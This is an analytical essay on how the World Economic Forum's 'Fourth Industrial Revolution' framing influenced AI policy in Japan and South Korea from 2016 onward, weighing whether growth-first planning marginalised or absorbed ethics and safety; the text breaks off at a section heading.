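# How Fourth Industrial Revolution Policy Shaped AI Governance in East Asia

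## What an industrial-revolution framing is and how its effects can be tested

The Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) is the claim that artificial intelligence, robotics and connected devices are starting a new industrial age. Klaus Schwab popularized the claim in January 2016 at the annual meeting of his World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. South Korea and Japan adopted it almost immediately, and both governments planned for AI under the 4IR label years before passing general AI laws.

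A framing is a way of describing an issue that makes some problems and remedies look central and others secondary. If AI is described as an industrial revolution, the obvious worries are falling behind, a shortage of skilled workers, and rules that slow firms down, whereas describing it as a hazardous product or a new source of power over citizens draws attention to injury and abuse. These descriptions can all be true at once. The important question for AI governance is whether putting industry first weakened work on ethics and safety.

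### Counting to four

Schwab counts four industrial revolutions. Steam engines and railways brought the first, electricity and the assembly line the second, and computers the third, which began in the 1960s. He describes the fourth as a fusion of physical, digital and biological technologies.

Slate's *The World Economic Forum Is Wrong. This Isn't the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) traced the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" to 1940, when Albert Carr applied it to modern communications in "America's Last Chance". Later writers applied it to atomic energy in 1948, electronics in 1955, computers in the 1970s and information in 1984. Unlike these earlier uses, the 2016 version gained political weight, partly because of developments in Germany.

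On 1 April 2011, just before the Hanover industrial fair, the Association of German Engineers published an article that introduced the term "Industrie 4.0". DFKI's *Ten Years of INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2021) attributes the article to Henning Kagermann of the engineering academy acatech, the AI professor Wolfgang Wahlster, and Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the federal research ministry. They proposed to fit machines, parts and warehouses with sensors and link them in one network, so that software could route each half-finished product to its next step. A factory could then make single customised items at a competitive price. In *Ten Years of Industrie 4.0* (2022), Kagermann and Wahlster recall that they wanted to make the German economy more resilient and competitive after the global financial crisis. Chancellor Angela Merkel used the term in a speech two days after the article appeared. In April 2013 a working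 group gave Merkel its recommendations, according to acatech's *Industrie 4.0*.

In *The Vision of “Industrie 4.0” in the Making*, the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer (2017) analysed more than 220 publications from 2009 to 2015 and traced the idea to consultants' reports about the declining competitiveness of older industrial economies. In January 2011, three months before Hanover, the World Economic Forum launched three manufacturing initiatives with participants from Volkswagen, Bosch and Daimler. Pfeiffer calls the result "professionally managed agenda setting" and doubts the accompanying growth forecasts. One forecast put the gain for Germany at 78 billion euros by 2025, but a later comparison of such studies concluded that the cost of investment would probably cancel out the growth. The dates fit Pfeiffer's account, though they don't prove that the Forum's projects produced the German slogan.

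Both accounts give competitiveness as the motive and report that the programme used humane language from the beginning. Kagermann and Wahlster describe "putting the human in the center", with trade unions involved and machines that would help older and disabled workers. Pfeiffer regards this language as a mantra, with little detail on how anyone would keep the promise. East Asian governments later used similar words. Japan calls its vision, Society 5.0, human-centred. Korea Information Society's *"Fourth Industrial Revolution" fever in Korea* (2017) records that President Moon Jae-in promised a "people-centered" revolution when he launched South Korea's presidential committee in 2017. Because the German programme used such language from the start, finding it in a later plan is weak evidence that ethics had become more important.

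Schwab extended a programme for factories to the whole of society. His book came out on 15 January 2016, and the Davos meeting that followed took the theme "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution" (World Economic Forum, *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All*, 2016).

### Whether a fourth revolution exists

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer who had already published *The Third Industrial Revolution*, objected before the meeting opened. Schwab had given three grounds for counting a new revolution: the speed of change, its breadth, and its impact on whole systems. In *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires With Its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme*, Rifkin (2016) replied that digital technology had met all three for decades, ever since chip makers began doubling capacity and halving costs. He also argued that the fusion of physical, digital and biological systems was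 not new, because digitisation by its nature turns sounds, images and genes into data. Rifkin counts a revolution only when new forms of communication, energy and transport converge, as the telegraph, coal and railways did in the nineteenth century. By that measure, the internet, renewable power and driverless vehicles belong to the third revolution, which is still under way.

Ian Moll, of the University of the Witwatersrand, applies a stricter test. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* takes the original British revolution as its model and requires deep change in technology, work, labour relations, social life and the world economy together. Moll finds none of these changes since 2016 and concludes that the term is an ideology that serves global elites whose economic order is in trouble. Another article, *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*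 (2023), denies that even the technological change amounts to a revolution. Defenders of the term reply that Moll uses the wrong test, since Schwab's definition rests on the fusion of technologies and doesn't require any one of them to be new. Moll also made the case before generative AI had spread, and it is now much harder to argue that AI merely continues older computing.

Still, a slogan can affect policy whether or not it is true. Rifkin and Moll show that calling these changes a fourth revolution was a choice, so a government that announced one could have described the same machines in other words.

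### The developmental state

South Korea and Japan already had experience of industrial planning when the World Economic Forum promoted the Fourth Industrial Revolution at Davos. Both are standard examples of the developmental state, in which government leads catch-up growth by choosing industries and steering private firms into them. After the Second World War, Japanese and later South Korean ministries gave firms in sectors such as steel, ships, cars and electronics credit and protection, and expected investment and exports in return.

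Scholars disagree about whether this kind of state still exists. Many argue that it suits only countries that are still catching up. In their view, once firms are rich and global and the country has reached the technological frontier, officials can no longer tell which technology will win, so they limit themselves to writing rules for markets. Thurbon and Weiss (2019), in *Economic statecraft at the frontier*, tested this argument against South Korea's policy on intelligent robots, a field that combines AI with mechanical engineering. The government named intelligent robots one of nine "new growth engines" in 2003, and four successive presidents promoted them. The chaebol, the country's large family-run conglomerates, held back at first, so officials worked with other firms. Stronger foreign competition later changed the conglomerates' minds.

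Evidence from one sector can't settle the argument for a whole economy, and Thurbon and Weiss grant that results in biotechnology and renewable energy were mixed. But the South Korean government had been promoting intelligent machines as an export industry for thirteen years when Schwab's book appeared, which makes it harder to attribute a growth-first approach to AI to the Davos slogan.

### Shared visions and inevitable futures

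The habit of seeing new technology as national development is older still. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed to be contained, while the dominant idea in South Korea was "atoms for development". Jasanoff and Kim argue that these ideas underlay the countries' very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

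Jasanoff and Kim called such pictures sociotechnical imaginaries. Jasanoff later defined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", based on a shared idea of the social order that science and technology can bring about. *Shaping the future*, by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, reviews 306 articles that use the concept and notes that Jasanoff widened it in 2015 from nations to companies, professions and social movements. Researchers can use the wider concept to look for rival visions within one country, which a study of official plans alone would miss.

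*Revolutionary Dreams*, Kasper Schiølin's 2020 article on Denmark, applied the concept to the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Schiølin calls what happened there future essentialism, the practice of presenting one future as inevitable, so that people discuss only how to adapt to it. The fixed future then serves as "a disciplining moral guideline in an otherwise messy and uncertain world", a phrase that *The Rise of Tech Ethics* (Frahm and Schiølin, 2024) quotes from the article.

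*Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a Daily Maverick essay by Schiølin and Jeremy Baskin of the University of Melbourne, shows the mechanism most clearly by comparing Denmark with South Africa. The Forum announces a coming epoch and publishes an index of how ready each country is for it. On one part of the index, Denmark scored 7.20 and South Africa 5.02. The scores draw heavily on surveys of executives, so a government climbs the ranking by doing what executives want. The two countries differ enormously in income and inequality, yet Denmark's prime minister led a "disruption" council and South Africa's president set up a 30-member commission. Once a government accepts the ranking, it debates only how fast to climb, and no longer whether to refuse some technologies or direct them to public rather than private benefit.

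That essay is a polemic about two countries, and later evidence from Denmark complicates it. *The need for speed*, a 2021 study of Danish digital policy papers from 2015 to 2020, found that talk of inevitability was prominent only until mid-2018. After that, the papers put more emphasis on non-economic values, and the government's aim shifted from adapting to technology towards influencing it. So a government can drop the language of inevitability within a few years. The shift came within months of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data and the start of the European Union's new data protection rules, and either might explain it better than a change of slogan.

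Texts have a further limit as evidence. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) found that 22 European strategies paired warnings about falling behind with promises of leadership, creating urgency through fear and hope. But Bucher and colleagues note that they cannot trace effects on anyone's behaviour from policy texts alone. Finding effects also requires looking at budgets, staff and penalties.

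### Ethics, product safety and frontier safety

"Ethics and safety" is too broad to test as a single category, because a government can take one part seriously and ignore the rest. Ethics here means fairness, privacy and accountability. A hiring program that rejects qualified women, with nobody answerable for it, is an ethics problem. Product safety covers physical or similar harm from a particular device or service, such as a delivery robot hitting a pedestrian or a diagnostic program missing a tumour. Frontier safety covers severe risks from the most capable models, such as loss of human control and help with weapons or cyberattacks.

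An industrial framing should reduce attention to product safety least, because industry ministries have dealt with dangerous machines for generations and defective goods hurt exports. Few governments had frontier safety on their agenda in 2016, so its absence from a plan of that year is weak evidence about the framing's effect. Its absence from a 2024 plan would be much stronger evidence.

### Three hypotheses and five tests

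The marginalisation hypothesis is that the growth framing left ethics and safety with less attention, money or legal force than they would otherwise have had. This could happen because officials have limited time, their superiors reward growth, and every rule looks like a delay in a race. *Repudiating the Fourth Industrial Revolution Discourse*, an analysis of national and intergovernmental strategies, found that their wording favours business, as the hypothesis requires. But this wording does not show that ethics and safety lost anything. Only comparison with other countries or periods can indicate what they would have received without the growth framing.

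On the absorption hypothesis, the framing redefined ethics and safety as conditions for adoption and competitiveness, and officials support ethics because people won't buy what they don't trust. Frahm and Schiølin describe how commitments to ethics can make a technological future look safe, and even like something a society has a duty to pursue. They also report criticism of "ethification", the use of ethics instruments at the expense of stricter legal accountability. Absorption can win ethics a budget that no appeal to rights would have won, but it leaves people worse off if their injuries don't put customers off.

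The weak-effect hypothesis is that ministries, industry interests or foreign pressure explain the policy, which would have looked much the same under another slogan. South Korea's 2003 robot programme is evidence for it. The best evidence would be a government that kept its policy after changing its slogan, or one that changed its policy after a scandal or a trading partner's new law while keeping its slogan.

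Five tests can help tell these apart. One relies on the difference between soft law (principles and guidelines that no authority can enforce with penalties) and hard law (duties backed by orders or fines).

| Test | If marginalisation is right | If absorption is right | If the effect is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the agenda | Ethics and safety come last or in an annex | They stand near the front, as a source of trust | Their place depends on which ministry wrote the plan |
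| Money and staff | Almost none beside the promotion budget | Funds go to certification, standards and public confidence | Funds follow old ministry budgets |
| Legal force | Soft law, or duties with wide exemptions | Hard law where it helps the market | Duties resemble older domestic law or foreign rules |
| Timing relative to promotion | Well after promotion | Together with promotion | After scandals, elections or foreign laws |
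| Harms named | Few, apart from falling behind | Harms that deter buyers and users | Harms from the latest scandal or international text |

Funding and binding law are stronger evidence of a framing's effect than a place on the agenda, which a government can grant without committing money or legal force. Timing is weak evidence, because rules for new technology tend to come late under any framing. More than one hypothesis can also be true at once, since the same government could absorb privacy and marginalise frontier safety in the same year.

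Suppose a country publishes a plan for its fourth industrial revolution in 2018, with a clause that reads, "Developers shall respect human dignity, so that the public can trust AI." If the clause is on page 90, no official has the job of applying it, and the ministry added it a year after the subsidies began, this looks like marginalisation. It is absorption if the clause has an office with forty staff and a quality mark that firms want for their advertising, but the office acts on biased loan decisions, which frighten customers, and ignores the monitoring of warehouse workers, which doesn't. If the ministry instead copied the clause from an international declaration it had already signed, and a neighbouring country with no talk of revolutions adopted the same sentence with the same budget and powers, the industrial-revolution framing probably made little difference.

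## The World Economic Forum, 2016 to 2026: from a Davos theme to advice for governments

Schwab first made his case in an article for *Foreign Affairs* on 12 December 2015. The World Economic Forum republished it on 14 January 2016, a day before his book came out. More than 2,500 people attended the Davos meeting that followed (World Economic Forum, 2016). By 2019 the Forum was running policy centres with governments and advising ministries on how to write a national AI strategy. Its advice included only some of the risks Schwab had named, and is much easier to trace in Tokyo than in Seoul.

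### Schwab's case and the risks in it

In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), Schwab gives examples for the three grounds that Rifkin disputed: speed, breadth and the effect on whole systems. He argues that change is exponential because each new technology helps people build the next. The spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet spread worldwide in less than a decade. On breadth, he writes that the new technologies change "who" people are as well as what they do.

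He compares Detroit with Silicon Valley to show that whole systems are changing. In 1990 Detroit's three biggest companies had revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees. In 2014 Silicon Valley's three biggest took in almost as much, $247 billion, with 137,000 employees. The comparison shows how few workers a digital company needs. But it covers only two industries, so it can't show that the same change is under way across the economy.

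Schwab calls momentous change inevitable, but he denies that technology is an outside force beyond human control and holds that people can shape the revolution's consequences. Schiølin's charge of future essentialism therefore fits only his claim that the revolution is inevitable.

Schwab expects "great benefits and big challenges in equal measure", and inequality worries him most. Consumers gain from cheap and convenient services, but robots and software replace labour, so most of the gains go to investors and innovators. A few large platforms also come to dominate their markets. He cites an estimate that the richest 1% already control half of the world's assets, and research linking inequality to violence and mental illness. His remedy for the platforms' power is openness and more "collaborative innovation", which is mild compared with the problem he describes.

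Schwab discusses ethics more specifically than most growth plans do. In one of his examples, an insurer offers a discount to customers who wear a health monitor. An employer then orders all its staff to wear one and fines those who refuse, which turns a free choice into a condition of work. He also cites Samsung's armed SGR-A1 robots, which guard the border between the two Koreas. Human operators controlled them when he wrote, but he notes that the robots could, once programmed, identify and engage people independently.

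Schwab also raises frontier safety in the book, which was published in January 2016. He quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two colleagues, who wrote that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". He doesn't develop the point, and turns to OpenAI, then a month-old non-profit, which he calls an "interesting development". Still, any official who read the book encountered the problem of control, so if later plans under the same slogan omit it, someone left it out after the book appeared.

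Schwab is less definite about who should act. For dangerous new technologies he wants binding law as well as voluntary standards, preferably without slowing research or growth. But he expects regulators to lag behind, and suggests that the private sector and other non-state actors may have to take the lead. He also fears that the world lacks the "consistent, positive and common narrative" about the revolution that he thinks it needs to "avoid a popular backlash". He is treating public unease as an obstacle to adoption, which is how ethics would enter policy under the absorption hypothesis.

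### Agile governance

Schwab proposes agile governance as a remedy for slow regulation. Under this approach, regulators keep adapting their rules and work closely with business and civil society. He writes that law can start by allowing everything that no rule forbids or by forbidding everything that no rule allows. South Korea's later principle of "permit first, regulate later" resembles the first approach. Schwab wants governments to blend the two, and he warns that agility should not mean frantic rule-making.

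The World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* turned the idea into a programme on 24 April 2018. The Forum's definition, reproduced in *How governance is changing in the 4IR*, begins with "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and adds that policy development is "no longer limited to governments". Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie, three members of the Forum's staff, later used the same definition in their chapter of a United Nations report, *Changing Mindsets to Realize the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development*.

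The definition combines revising rules often with letting people outside government help write them, but a government could do either without the other. A ministry could update its rules every year and still draft them alone, or let companies draft rules that then stand for decades. Frequent revision may help safety, because officials can tighten a rule as soon as a new danger appears. Sharing the drafting is more contentious, and the Forum built its centres around it.

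### The centre in Tokyo

The Forum opened its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in March 2017. The World Economic Forum's *Brazil, Denmark, UAE Join Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018) lists Japan among the governments already taking part by June 2018, along with 61 businesses. Their task was to "co-design" policy for new technologies. By January 2019 the network had passed 100 businesses and governments, including five G7 countries, according to the World Economic Forum (2019).

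Japan went further than membership and hosted a sister centre. Asia Pacific Initiative's *Establishment of “World Economic Forum Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan”* (2018) announced the centre, which was based in Tokyo. Its founders were the Forum, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and Asia Pacific Initiative, a Tokyo think tank. Executives from NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Chemical, Suntory and Sompo joined the press conference in Davos. METI already had a Fourth Industrial Revolution Policy Office, which served as its contact for the project. The centre's stated purpose was to close the "governance gap" between fast technology and slower institutions, and its areas of study included a "legislative system that promotes innovation".

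Shared staff are the strongest link. Chizuru Suga, who had helped oversee financial technology at METI, ran the centre from its opening in July 2018 until 2021 and then returned to the civil service. In the World Economic Forum's *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023), Suga calls the centre a "skunk work", a small unit that operates outside the normal hierarchy. Her colleague Fumiko Kudo also sat on METI's expert group on cross-border data from November 2021.

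In 2021 the centre also wrote a white paper on trust and governance with METI volunteers and Hitachi. In 2023 it ran official events for the G7 ministers' meetings that Japan hosted.

Wording probably also passed between the centre and METI. Teruka Sumiya, who worked on agile governance at the centre, recalls that few people knew the term in early 2020. In late 2021 a Japanese government commission adopted five digital principles, including agile governance, and the G7 digital ministers acknowledged the concept in their 2023 declaration. It is hard to tell who borrowed from whom, because METI was writing its own reports on governance in the same years and staff moved between the two bodies.

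Larger claims about C4IR Japan's influence need more caution because they come from the centre itself. Kudo credits its policy dialogues with contributing to Data Free Flow with Trust, the proposal for cross-border data that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe made at Davos in January 2019, but the dialogue series on data had begun only two months earlier. Abe said in his speech that data replaces capital as what drives everything in "Society 5.0". The centre reproduced the speech on slides that year and put "Society 5.0" beside "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which shows only that the two vocabularies were easy to combine.

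Suga's recollections also weaken the idea that the Forum brought its agenda to Japan. Several years before the centre opened, she was already worried that financial laws became obsolete within a year of being updated. She asked a group of lawyers to find the cause, and they argued for replacing Japan's separate laws for each industry with more flexible ones. Suga writes that she was still unfamiliar with the concept of a Fourth Industrial Revolution at the time. The Forum therefore gave a venue, partners and international prestige to a reform campaign that already existed inside METI. This supports the weak-effect hypothesis for the content of Japanese policy, though the Forum may well have sped the policy up.

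The centre did work on ethics, usually to set conditions for using data. In January 2020 its health team proposed "authorized public purpose access" as a way for researchers to use genetic and other sensitive records while respecting patients' rights. It permits some uses in the public interest without relying solely on consent. The centre counts amendments to Japanese health law in 2020 and 2023 as applications of the idea. Patients might gain from better research and clearer limits on access, but the project began because people wanted to use the records. On a smaller scale, the city of Tsukuba began privacy impact assessments in March 2023, following a model policy from the centre's smart-city alliance.

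### The thinner trail in Seoul

South Korea's counterpart was the Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (KPC4IR), which belongs to KAIST, a leading science and technology university. KPC4IR describes itself as a partner of the Forum and the Korean government in developing and piloting policy frameworks, and it wants national policy "to focus not just on regulation but also promotion". Its account of itself names no joint project or shared staff, so it is evidence only of a partnership and a common vocabulary.

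The Forum had no centre in South Korea until 2024, seven years after President Moon launched the presidential committee. The business agency of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, hosts the centre, C4IR Korea, which works mainly with start-ups. Its partners include three venture-business associations and NAVER Cloud. The South Korean government could adopt the slogan from Davos without taking any detailed advice, and there is no documented connection between the Forum's staff and the committee's plans.

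### The 2019 framework, step by step

The Forum gave its most direct advice on AI in August 2019, when it published *A Framework for Developing a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The lead authors were Lofred Madzou and Punit Shukla, from the San Francisco centre's network. They and their colleagues studied the plans of countries including Canada, France, India and Singapore, interviewed officials, and developed a four-step procedure for what they called a "minimum viable" strategy, intended for governments without a national AI strategy.

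| Step | What the government does | Where ethics comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the country | Lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats under nine headings, such as workforce, infrastructure and industry adoption | No heading of its own; "regulation" is the nearest |
| Set targets | Chooses targets for capacity, investment, adoption and regulation | Within the target for regulation |
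| Plan the contents | Covers data protection and ethics, research, workforce, strategic sectors and international collaboration | In the opening item, beside data protection |
| Implement | Assigns roles, deadlines, budgets and a coordinating agency | No separate role or budget |

The assessment favours promotion from the start. Its nine headings cover what helps or hinders an AI industry, but not whom AI might harm. Madzou and Shukla present Finland's analysis as a model. That analysis listed "a culture of avoiding risks" among the country's weaknesses and the protection of individuals and privacy among its opportunities. In the next step the Forum describes privacy and ethical standards as "enabling regulation", which implies that they matter because they let AI spread.

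The third step gives ethics much more attention. Madzou and Shukla address it in their first item, where they name bias, discrimination, unexplainable decisions and the loss of autonomy, rights and recourse. They call for a "robust regulatory framework" and point to the European Union's data protection regulation, which is legally binding. They also quote China's plan, which promises a system of traceability and accountability, and a French proposal for an independent ethics committee. Their reasoning still begins with the supply of data. They argue that AI depends on data, so people and organisations need to trust each other enough to keep sharing it.

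The fourth step includes little of this. Its list of roles covers ministries, legislatures, standards bodies, industry groups, companies and universities. It leaves out trade unions, consumer groups and other civil society organisations, although the introduction mentions civil society. The budget item covers public-sector initiatives and fiscal incentives for private companies, with nothing for a regulator or for people who suffer harm. The closing chart reduces the first item of the third step to one word, "Regulation". A government could follow the whole procedure and end up with good principles and an AI promotion agency but no one to enforce the principles.

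Madzou and Shukla also leave out the problem of control. Schwab had quoted the doubt that AI could be controlled, but they assure governments that "AI technologies have no other objectives than the ones that we assigned them". This misses Russell's concern that a capable system can do serious damage while pursuing a badly chosen objective. Frontier safety was still a minority interest among governments in 2019, but the Forum's founding text had included it, so the omission is stronger evidence of marginalisation than it would be in a plan by a ministry that had never encountered the idea. Absorption better describes what happened to ordinary ethics, which the Forum treated prominently and tied to trust and adoption.

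Madzou and Shukla urge countries to write strategies "not to win the global AI race" but to protect and provide for their citizens, so they would dispute a purely commercial reading. However, their procedure gives officials detailed help with talent and investment and much less with protection.

In East Asia, the Forum seems to have taken advice from Tokyo rather than given it. Madzou and Shukla's framework draws two worked examples from Japan's existing AI strategy, so it can't have shaped that strategy. The first is a forecast, based on a METI study, that the shortage of specialists in AI, big data and connected devices would grow from about 15,000 people in 2016 to almost 48,000 in 2020. The second is a three-phase plan to move from separate uses of AI in each field to a connected system across all of them. The framework doesn't mention South Korea.

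### Who should write the rules

The obvious objection to the centres is that companies help write rules they will later have to obey. The World Economic Forum's announcement of the Tokyo centre, *Japan to Take Lead in Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), openly described top businesses and governments as working together "to build the policies and rules". Schiølin and Baskin complain that the Forum's readiness rankings reward governments for doing what executives want, and this complaint applies more strongly to a centre where executives help design the policy.

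Hitachi, for example, worked closely with the Forum. Its chairman took part in the January 2018 announcement, the company co-wrote the 2021 paper on trust and governance, and its chief technology officer spoke on trust at the Forum's summit that April. The centre's record lists six participants in the session on AI governance held before the G7 digital ministers' meeting in 2023: a Japanese minister, a professor and executives from Meta, Microsoft, Google and NEC. Organisers then presented a summary of each session to ministers. The AI session had a narrower range of interests than any of the others, which included one on inclusion with representatives of women's and youth groups.

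The Forum defends its approach by arguing that officials who don't understand a technology write rules that fail or quickly go out of date, as Suga had seen in finance, and that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Its *Global Technology Governance* also urges governments to open policy-making to new groups and to base responsible use on human rights and ethics. UNICEF and the UN human rights office joined the network in 2019. Ministries and parliaments still decide whether a proposal becomes law, however it begins.

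This is a good argument for consulting engineers but a weaker one for letting their employers help draft the rules, because a regulator can demand technical evidence from a company and then write the rule itself. The disagreement is about who else takes part and who can say no. Inviting civil society does little for a warehouse worker if the partners have already chosen the topic and the pilot project. But the Japanese record shows only that companies had access, not that any company removed a safety duty from a law, so it supports a suspicion of capture without proving it.

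### New names and new measures

By the mid-2020s the Forum was moving away from its slogan, "Fourth Industrial Revolution". In October 2025 it co-hosted a summit in Kuala Lumpur called "Powering the Intelligent Age". The World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) introduces five new centres, all from January 2026, and none uses the slogan in its name. They include the Centre for AI-Driven Innovation in London, the European Centre for AI Excellence in Paris, and two centres in Abu Dhabi, one for "Intelligent Future" and one for "Frontier Technologies" (quantum computing, robotics and space). The network itself and most of the older centres have kept their names.

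The Tokyo centre no longer appears on the network's map, and the Forum gives no reason for its absence. The Forum once described the centre as the network's first member, but its 2026 report gives that place to the centre in the United Arab Emirates, which opened in 2019. Tokyo staff were writing farewells by June 2023, when the head of the mobility project thanked colleagues at "the end of this remarkable project".

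The 2026 report has five themes: public services, skills, frontier technologies, industrial competitiveness and collaboration. Ethics and safety are not among them. Most of its results concern people, money and output. Azerbaijan enrolled 52,500 citizens in online courses, and a training scheme in the Indian state of Telangana placed 72% of its students. Telangana also aims to attract $25 billion of investment and create 500,000 jobs through a new life sciences policy. C4IR Korea reports that it has a community of more than 130 founders, investors and policy-makers and has selected 30 start-ups.

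Safety is a minor topic in the report. Malaysia's centre lists the Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes among its partners, but the report describes no project with either. The most detailed safety example is a framework for dealing with debris in orbit, which a Saudi centre drew up with 52 participants from 11 countries. The centre's director justifies the work by calling debris "a direct and escalating tax on the global space economy". The headline result is a 100% endorsement rate, and the results don't include the number of collisions or the amount of debris.

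Staff at the Tokyo centre had judged their work differently in 2023. They were proudest of revised laws, municipal rules and a ministerial declaration, all of which concerned governance, though many were meant to speed up digital business. The comparison is imperfect because one source is a single centre's memoir and the other is a report on a whole network. Even so, the Forum's new vocabulary has not brought more attention to ethics or safety, and "responsible" now mostly modifies "adoption", as in C4IR Korea's description of its mission.

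## South Korea, 2016 to 2019: a presidential committee and a growth plan for AI

South Korea picked up the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" from Davos in January 2016. In March, AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul. Koreans take pride in the game, which they call baduk, and most had expected Lee to win. His defeat seemed to prove that the revolution was real. By the end of 2017 the country had a presidential committee for the revolution and a plan to bring AI into almost every industry.

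### A slogan and a shock

According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *South Korea's Science and Technology* (2024), Koreans first paid attention to the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" because of the Davos meeting, and the "AlphaGo shock" then spread it through the media. The AlphaGo match made the claim from Davos that every industry was about to change believable to people who had never read Schwab.

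Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* reports that President Park Geun-hye's government overhauled its research strategy after the match and pledged one trillion won over five years. The government also planned to train 6,500 experts for the new industries and put 20.2 billion won (about $18 million) into AI projects with companies. It took Lee's defeat mainly as a warning that South Korea was falling behind, though the defeat could as easily have started a debate about how people can supervise a machine that outplays them.

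In a survey by the Hyundai Research Institute, 90% of Korean firms knew little or nothing about the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and around 70% were not preparing for it. The public worried mainly about work. Nearly nine in ten people expected the job market to shrink, and 76% feared that technological change threatened their own jobs. This fear influenced what politicians later meant by a "people-centered" revolution.

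### The plan of December 2016

On 27 December 2016 the government published its *Mid- to Long-Term Master Plan in Preparation for the Intelligent Information Society*. The term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" appeared only in the subtitle. Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea* records that the government allocated 134.8 billion won (about $117 million) to research and development in the field at the same time.

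*South Korea as a Fourth Industrial Revolution Middle Power* (Dongwoo Kim, 2021) lists the plan's three goals: to secure world-class technology, apply it in every industry, and reform social policy in response. Much of the plan's detail concerned data. DataGovHub's *Republic of Korea AI Strategy* describes measures to convert government records into formats suited to machine learning and to let businesses share their clients' personal information with other businesses if the clients consented. Officials had held six public seminars between June and September 2016.

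The ministries also listed a proper ethical and legal framework for the new technologies among their main tasks, so ethics was part of South Korea's AI planning from the start. But the government acted on growth first, which supports the critics. On 16 February 2017, seven weeks after the plan, the science ministry announced a programme of regulatory reform for AI, virtual reality and financial technology. Mondaq's *Summary of Regulatory Reform Plan of AI, VR and Fintech* describes the programme as a way to promote industries critical to growth. The first official ethics charter followed in 2018 and was not binding.

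### An election and a committee

Park lost office in March 2017 after a corruption scandal, and the Fourth Industrial Revolution became an issue in the election to replace her. Moon Jae-in, who won, wanted a presidential committee to direct the effort. His rival Ahn Cheol-soo, a former software entrepreneur, called this top-down control and wanted private companies to lead. Both assumed that South Korea had to win the revolution. Im Il, a professor of information systems at Yonsei University, told Korea Exposé that candidates were using the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" "to package themselves as experts in industry and economics".

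Moon launched the committee in October 2017. He and Schwab agreed to collaborate in April 2018, when the committee already had a plan, according to So Young Kim's timeline in *Roles of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Inclusive Growth during the Pandemic* (2020).

The committee had modest powers, although the OECD's *Plan to Respond to the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Innovative Growth* (2025) calls it the "central policy coordination body". It reviewed plans, made recommendations to ministries about once a year and held "hackathons" on disputed regulations, while the ministries kept their own programmes. Its special committees brought in many outsiders. Smart City Korea's *Smart City Special Committee under the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee* reports that one of them had 23 private experts and six government members. That special committee could only give advice, which covered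 law, technical standards and foreign cooperation.

### I-KOREA 4.0

In November 2017 Moon's ministries jointly issued the *Human-Centered Fourth Industrial Revolution Response Plan for Innovative Growth*, known as I-KOREA 4.0. According to OpenGov Asia, the "I" stands for intelligence, innovation, inclusiveness and interaction.

The plan opens with unusual criticism of past governments, which it says relied on big business and pursued growth while neglecting the quality of life. Over ten years GDP had risen by 28.6%, but an official index of the quality of life had risen by only 11.8%. Potential growth was also slowing, from 3.7% a year in 2006–2010 to a forecast 2.8% in 2016–2020. The plan presents the Fourth Industrial Revolution as a solution to both problems, because smart machines would raise productivity and also reduce traffic jams, pollution and the cost of care. It uses "human-centred"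 to mean that everyone shares the proceeds of growth. This commitment concerns the distribution of income and services more than protection from faulty or unfair AI systems.

The government set out four directions: projects to apply AI in industry and society, stronger technology, better infrastructure and rules for new industries, and a response to social change. In a Japanese translation by the trade agency JETRO, the projects take up 21 of the 39 pages on these directions, while the response to social change takes up five, covering skills, education, job insurance, cyber threats and ethics. To choose the projects, officials began with a McKinsey estimate of where AI would have the largest economic effect, then added fields such as public safety and defence.

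As one would expect of an industrial plan, it handled product safety better than ethics, tying safety duties to specific products and setting deadlines for them. Officials aimed to increase the number of smart factories from 2,800 to 20,000 by 2022, and scheduled safety criteria for robots that work beside people. They wanted partly self-driving cars on motorways by 2020 and promised rules on inspection, recalls, liability and insurance by the same date.

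The drafters also knew of broader dangers. They mentioned Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down 16 hours after release because it was producing racist abuse. They also cited the Asilomar conference of January 2017, where AI researchers agreed on principles for developing the technology. Their summary said the principles covered research goals, ethics, cooperation, safety and responsibility, but it left out the warnings about self-improving systems and superintelligence, the concerns that make frontier safety distinctive.

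The plan cites international rankings throughout, including one by the Swiss bank UBS that placed South Korea 25th in readiness for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, behind Japan (12th) and Taiwan (16th). The Japan Science and Technology Agency adds that South Korea came 83rd for labour market flexibility. The plan also quotes a World Economic Forum ranking on regulation. Two years later, the national AI strategy turned two of the Forum's rankings into official targets. One was for South Korea to rise from 37th to the top ten for the growth of innovative companies by 2030. Schiølin and Baskin had described rankings shaping policy in this way in Denmark and South Africa. The Forum's influence on the South Korean government is clearer here than in any exchange of staff.

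### Data, network, AI

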